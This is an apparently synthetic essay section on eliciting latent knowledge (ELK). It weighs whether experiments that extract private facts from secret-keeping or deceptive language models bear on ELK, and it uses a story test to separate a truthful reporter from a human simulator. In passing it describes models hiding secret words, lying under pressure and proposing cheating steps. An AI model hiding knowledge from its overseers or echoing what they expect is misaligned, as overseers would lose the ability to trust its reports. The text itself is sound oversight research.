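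The activation oracle experiments test both generalisation and translation, but most of the translation is into words the model had already encountered alongside the fact. Biographies are stated facts, people routinely name the topic of a text, and the three secrets were easy to put into words. None of these tests resembles asking an oracle what AlphaZero represents about a position, or whether a drone that has only learned to steer represents a wall. The oracle would probably answer either question, because Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses wrongly and hasn't learned to say when it is unsure.

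Better training may help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on a better set of conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the studied model wrote. According to the paper, the largest gains should come from improving the part of the training that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the text before or after a given set of activations. This part is attractive for ELK because researchers can expand it without knowing the right answers. But it rewards the oracle for recovering text, which is also the skill that text inversion relies on.

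## What success or failure with private facts shows

An activation oracle that names Taboo's secret word has found a private fact, meaning one the model could state in a sentence but its overseer didn't know. Researchers now have several ways of getting such facts out of models, and some work very well. Someone could accept all of those results and still doubt that they have much to do with ELK. Some parts of the argument for that doubt are much stronger than others.

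### The sceptical argument

1. In these experiments, the hidden content is a sentence that the overseer would understand.
2. The hard cases of ELK require a mapping between the model's concepts and the overseer's, which are unlike each other.
3. A method can extract the sentence without being able to find the mapping.

So a method's success in these experiments doesn't show that it solves ELK.

This is a reconstruction, though some researchers' writing supports parts of it. Christiano and colleagues describe the mapping problem, but most of these experiments came after their report. Cywiński and colleagues trained in their secrets with a single round of fine-tuning, and they worry that secrets a model picks up more organically may be spread more widely through the network and so be harder to find. That worry is about locating secrets, and it would apply even if every secret took the form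 of a sentence.

The conclusion is modest and hard to dispute. The premises don't support the stronger conclusion that experiments with private facts have no bearing on ELK, because a test can provide evidence for something without proving it. The stronger conclusion is also false, since researchers could run at least one such experiment that does bear on ELK.

### How much of the hidden content is a sentence

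Recent work mostly fits the first premise. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer that has to recover what an assistant believes when the assistant is inclined to say something else. In its tests, the assistant may have changed an ethical judgment under pressure from a user, given an answer it doesn't believe, denied being an AI, or proposed a step in a coding task that amounts to cheating. An overseer would understand any of these from a one-sentence description.

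*Split Personality Training* uses the phrase "latent knowledge" for similar material. Its second persona could reveal such knowledge when asked very general questions that named no particular task or bias. In manual tests on a model with a well-known political bias, the persona reliably talked about the bias. A persona that can do this can already put what it reports into words. Anthropic's lie-detector research defines a lie in a way that guarantees the first premise, because it treats whatever a model says when nobody is pressing it as the model's belief.

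Unlike the others, one of the observer's tests is closer to the drone that steers around a wall than to a hidden story. A model's estimate of some quantity can shift when the prompt contains unrelated information about values or preferences, and the observer has to track that shift. In a hypothetical example, a model might give a higher figure for the number of bicycles in a city after the user mentions loving bicycles. The overseer would understand a report of this influence, but the model may never have been given a description of it. Researchers can still measure the influence by asking the question with and without the extra information.

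The first premise is therefore true of most experiments that people describe as eliciting hidden or latent knowledge, but it is plainly false of the grandmasters' chess puzzles. Such exceptions don't weaken the sceptical argument, which only concerns experiments in which the model could state the knowledge in a sentence.

### A private fact that separates the two reporters

Suppose a model reads a whole story and the overseer reads only an extract, which is marked in the model's copy. The extract suggests that the cook betrayed the captain, but a later chapter reveals that the navigator did it. Researchers train a reporter on 1,000 questions from many such stories, using the overseer's answers as labels. These questions, such as which port the ship sailed from, can all be answered correctly from the extracts. The researchers then ask the reporter 100 questions on which the extracts point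 to the wrong answer.

A direct translator and a human simulator would both match all 1,000 labels. On the remaining questions, the direct translator answers from the whole story and accuses the navigator, while the human simulator answers from the extract and accuses the cook. If the reporter gives the true answer 95 times out of 100, it isn't simulating its overseer.

Friedl and colleagues have a similar example about computer code. An engineer labels short programs as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. The model might learn to predict whether a program is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference appears only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call such training ambiguous between two goals. For the story, the ambiguity can be written as

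$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U_{\text{truth}}] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U_{\text{overseer}}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

Here $S$ is the set of training situations and $\pi$ is a way of answering questions. $U_{\text{truth}}$ rewards true answers, and $U_{\text{overseer}}$ rewards answers the overseer believes. A separating test needs this equation to hold throughout training, and it needs a situation outside $S$ where the answers that score best on $U_{\text{overseer}}$ score badly on $U_{\text{truth}}$. Their theorem shows that ambiguous training may produce the simulator. An experiment can show which reporter a particular method produces in a particular model.

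This refutes the strong version of the sceptical argument, because the result bears directly on generalisation, one of the two difficulties in ELK, even though the private fact is in plain English.

The test works only if nobody trains on the private answers. If researchers added 50 questions about the navigator to the training set, the reporter could learn from them to distrust the extract. Its success would then depend on labels that no real overseer could supply.

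The same rule has to cover every other choice that affects the result, including the wording of a prompt, the layer a probe reads and when to stop training. Mallen and colleagues give a small example of how private answers can influence a method. Their consistency-based methods find a direction in the activations but don't determine which end means "true". When these methods learned from all the questions, including Bob's, the researchers used the correct answers to decide. This is a single bit of information, and an overseer could probably get it from easy questions. Using private answers to choose the best of ten prompts could affect the result much more.

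Two other details are easy to get wrong. The extract has to mislead the overseer. If it only left out the betrayal, the simulator would have to guess, and a reporter that was right half the time could be either a simulator or a poor reader. The model must also be able to tell what the overseer has read. Otherwise it can't simulate the overseer, and its honest answers are weak evidence of what it would do if it could.

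Few existing experiments have this form. Hidden-text debates measure whether a judge reaches the right answer, not what a reporter learns from the judge's labels. In the quirky-model experiments, the trusted examples include questions that Bob gets wrong. The measurement-tampering datasets come closest, because their trusted examples don't distinguish a real diamond from a good fake.

Average accuracy can be a misleading score for such a test. The score that matters is accuracy on the questions the overseer gets wrong. Suppose the overseer is wrong on 100 of 1,000 two-option questions. A human simulator always agrees with the overseer, so it is 90% accurate but catches none of the mistakes. A reporter that is only 80% accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the overseer's, disagrees with the overseer on about 80 of the 100 mistakes. It also raises about 180 false alarms, which may be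 acceptable when the goal is to protect a diamond. Mallen and colleagues make the general point that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as its errors don't coincide with theirs.

Translation is trivial in the story because a later chapter says almost outright that the navigator did it. This also affects what the test shows about generalisation, because a direct translator, which answers from the whole story, is probably simpler than a reporter that simulates the overseer. Both have to read the story, but the simulator also has to track which pages the overseer has seen and work out what someone would conclude from them. Training is therefore unusually likely to find the direct translator here, whereas in the SmartVault the translator may be the more complicated of the two.

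A pass would therefore be weaker evidence about ELK than it first appears, even on generalisation. A failure would be more worrying, because training would have produced the simulator in a case where honesty was probably easier to learn. Researchers could test intermediate cases by making the translation gradually harder. The decisive chapter could be written in another language, then in a code, and finally replaced by raw readings from sensors on the ship. If the reporter began giving the overseer's answer at some point, that would help show how the two difficulties interact.

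### Whether models think in human concepts

The premise that models use concepts unlike ours is the least certain of the three. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and it would be strange if they got good at predicting what people say about diamonds without anything like the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer a wide range of hypothetical questions about what the words mean. They also accept that models may think mostly in human concepts, and the many familiar chess ideas found in AlphaZero partly support this.

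On the other side, people who looked inside large language models in 2021 found some structures they recognised and many they didn't. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become harder to understand as they overtook people. AlphaZero again offers some support, because a few of its concepts were new to world champions. Neither body of evidence settles the matter. Structures that nobody recognises may still implement familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, and chess is a narrow domain in which human experts had already found many of the useful ideas.

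Finding human concepts inside a model also wouldn't show what the model uses them for. A predictor might track the room using its own concepts and use the concept "diamond" only to predict what people will say about the room. A reporter that relied on that use of "diamond" would be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues expected that if models become less comprehensible, it will get harder to tell whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

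Even an alien model might be easier to translate than the premise suggests. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that renders the results as video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but by watching the simulation they might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, because the right correspondence could "click into place". This hope didn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because they wanted a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model, and they didn't have one.

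The premise is false if it means that every hard case of ELK needs such a mapping. In the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, the human simulator can arise without any difference in concepts. Mallen and colleagues place the main difficulty of ELK elsewhere, in finding patterns that generalise to questions nobody can check. The premise is more plausible as a claim about some hard cases, which is all the sceptical argument requires.

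This is slightly awkward for the sceptic, because if models turn out to think largely in human concepts, most of what is left of ELK is generalisation, which a separating test with private facts can study. Such tests are least informative if models' concepts are very unlike ours.

### Whether one skill comes without the other

A method can extract a sentence without finding a mapping. For example, writing the start of a model's reply helps only if the model has an answer ready to give. But a probe doesn't need the model to have a sentence, so its success on private facts might come from something that would also help in the SmartVault. How far a success carries over depends on how the method achieved it, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

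Tests with private facts can also favour the wrong method for ELK. Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor either single words read from the secret-keeping models' activations or written descriptions of the models' features. The single words worked better overall. The researchers attribute this to words being more direct evidence for the kind of secrets they tested, whereas the descriptions are broader and vary in quality. If the hidden knowledge could not be captured in a single word, a broad description might be more useful.

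A method can also make progress on translation but fail on private facts. The method used to extract new concepts from AlphaZero made some progress on translation, but it wasn't designed to overcome a model's training to keep a secret, and there is no particular reason to expect it to find Taboo's secret word. A complete solution to ELK should handle both problems, because it is supposed to work however training has shaped the model. But a method that solves only translation could still be valuable, even if it fails on private facts.

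### How much a pass or a failure should change anyone's mind

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that, before any test, a researcher gives a method a 10% chance of being a true solution to ELK. The researcher thinks a true solution would pass a test with private facts 95% of the time, and that a method that isn't a solution would pass 70% of the time. For 1,000 such methods, the expected results are:

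| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not solutions | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

Of the 725 methods that pass, 95 are solutions:

$$P(\text{solution} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.13$$

A pass therefore raises the estimate from 10% to 13%. Of the 275 methods that fail, only 5 are solutions, so a failure lowers the estimate to about 2%. A pass multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and a failure divides them by 6, so an easy test is much better at eliminating methods than at confirming them.

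The 70% is the most important of these guesses because it covers all the ways a method can pass without solving ELK. Some of those ways require very little skill. Mallen and colleagues tried probes with random weights, reversing any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions. They found that these probes somewhat commonly separated true statements from false ones reasonably well.

Repeating the test adds little evidence. A method that passes because there is a sentence to find will probably pass the next test for the same reason, so the results aren't independent. Five passes would raise the estimate to about 34% if they were independent, but the true figure would be much closer to 13%. A separating test is more useful because it catches human simulators. If only 30% of the methods that aren't solutions could pass it, a pass would raise the estimate from 10% to 26%, and a failure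 would lower it to less than 1%.

All of this assumes that a true solution almost never fails, which is optimistic because a method may fail for reasons peculiar to the experiment. For example, Cywiński and colleagues consider the poor results on Taboo specific to that setup.

In another example, a consistency-based method was tested on one of the quirky models, Mistral 7B. It recovered 67% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers when every question had the same format. It recovered none of the gap when the researchers mixed ten or more formats, but 52% when they kept the mixture and ended each prompt with the same standard question. The mixture hadn't made the model significantly less accurate. Someone who had tested only on the mixture might have given up on the method.

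Suppose 40% of experiments have a flaw that makes any method fail, even a true solution. A true solution would now pass 57% of the time and other methods 42% of the time. A pass still raises the estimate to 13%, because the flaw reduces both pass rates by the same proportion, but a failure now lowers it only to about 8%. The asymmetry has disappeared, and a pass now changes the estimate slightly more than a failure does.

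A failure is strong evidence against a reporter's training method only when researchers have ruled out flaws in the experiment. They can vary the format and the way they implant the fact, and check that the model uses it. They can also train a second reporter on the private answers. If that reporter also fails, the problem is in the model or the questions, and the first reporter's failure is weak evidence against its method. The second reporter is only for comparison, so training it doesn't break the rule against using private answers.

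### Two kinds of optimism

In the comments under his 2021 post about the French experiment, Christiano discussed what such results would show. A commenter distinguished two reasons to think people will be able to oversee capable AI. Optimism about generalisation is the view that people won't be able to train a model directly on some important questions, but that honesty learned on easier questions will carry over to them. Optimism about scalable oversight is the view that, with enough help from AI, people will be able to get all or nearly all questions right. Models could summarise the arguments on both sides, produce scientific findings that people can check, and guide them through long chains of smaller questions.

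The commenter thought that a negative result with French would count against the first view but not the second, and Christiano agreed. By the same reasoning, hidden-text debates mostly test optimism about oversight, while the story with the misleading extract tests optimism about generalisation, so good results from one give little reason to expect good results from the other.

The commenter and Christiano disagreed about what the French experiment would find. The commenter very roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, whereas Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. Some of the difference may come from what each would count as success. The commenter expected the model to answer many held-out questions correctly and impress a lot of people, but also to give some plausible but wrong answers. If those made up a substantial share, the commenter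 thought it would be irresponsible to rely on the model for important decisions. Christiano also set a high standard for a method meant to work at any scale, requiring the answers to reflect everything the system knows.

Another commenter asked how Christiano would interpret an unclear result, in which a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time and a model trained only to be coherent does so 17% of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively call that negative, but would also want to look at individual cases to see whether the second model had learned the wrong thing or the question was ambiguous. A test with private facts would need the same care, because a reporter that gives the true answer on 83 of 100 questions is not clearly either a direct translator or a human simulator.

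The deeper disagreement was about training for plausibility. Christiano argued that as people add checks, they rule out more ways of answering badly, until perhaps only a few isolated ways of answering remain, and the truth might be the easiest of those to learn. The first commenter doubted that the remaining possibilities would be isolated, because a completely honest model would pass the checks, but so might a coherent model that was often wrong, or anything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent takes a lot of work and requires understanding what people mean by the words.

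The commenter gave plausibility training less than a 1% chance of working on its own, because people had in effect already tried it. The commenter put the chance that honesty would generalise without it well below 50%. Christiano didn't think anyone had really tried it, since nobody had asked a model several questions about the same text and compared the answers. The commenter agreed that this was fair. Christiano thought that if the combination worked, one of its two parts would more likely than not have worked alone.

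Christiano saw the two kinds of optimism as compatible. He usually thought about scalable oversight, but suspected it couldn't handle some cases. He suggested relying on generalisation where it works and using the resulting answers in oversight. For instance, if a reporter could be trusted on what is happening in the vault right now, debaters could build on its answers when arguing about a plan.

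Christiano thought a mapping from a model's internal vocabulary to English was more likely to generalise than good decisions were, because honest translation is the same task everywhere, while good decisions follow no uniform pattern. The commenter thought honesty might generalise somewhat better in translation, but probably not completely.

The commenter was much more pessimistic about asking people to supervise questions about what a network's activations mean than questions about French. People who don't know French can use shared Latin roots and a sense of how grammar works to look for inconsistencies, but they have nothing comparable for activations. Christiano was about equally optimistic about both, although he saw many other difficulties with activations. If the commenter is right, even a clear success with French would carry over poorly to a model with alien concepts, and a success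 with the navigator and the cook would carry over even less well.
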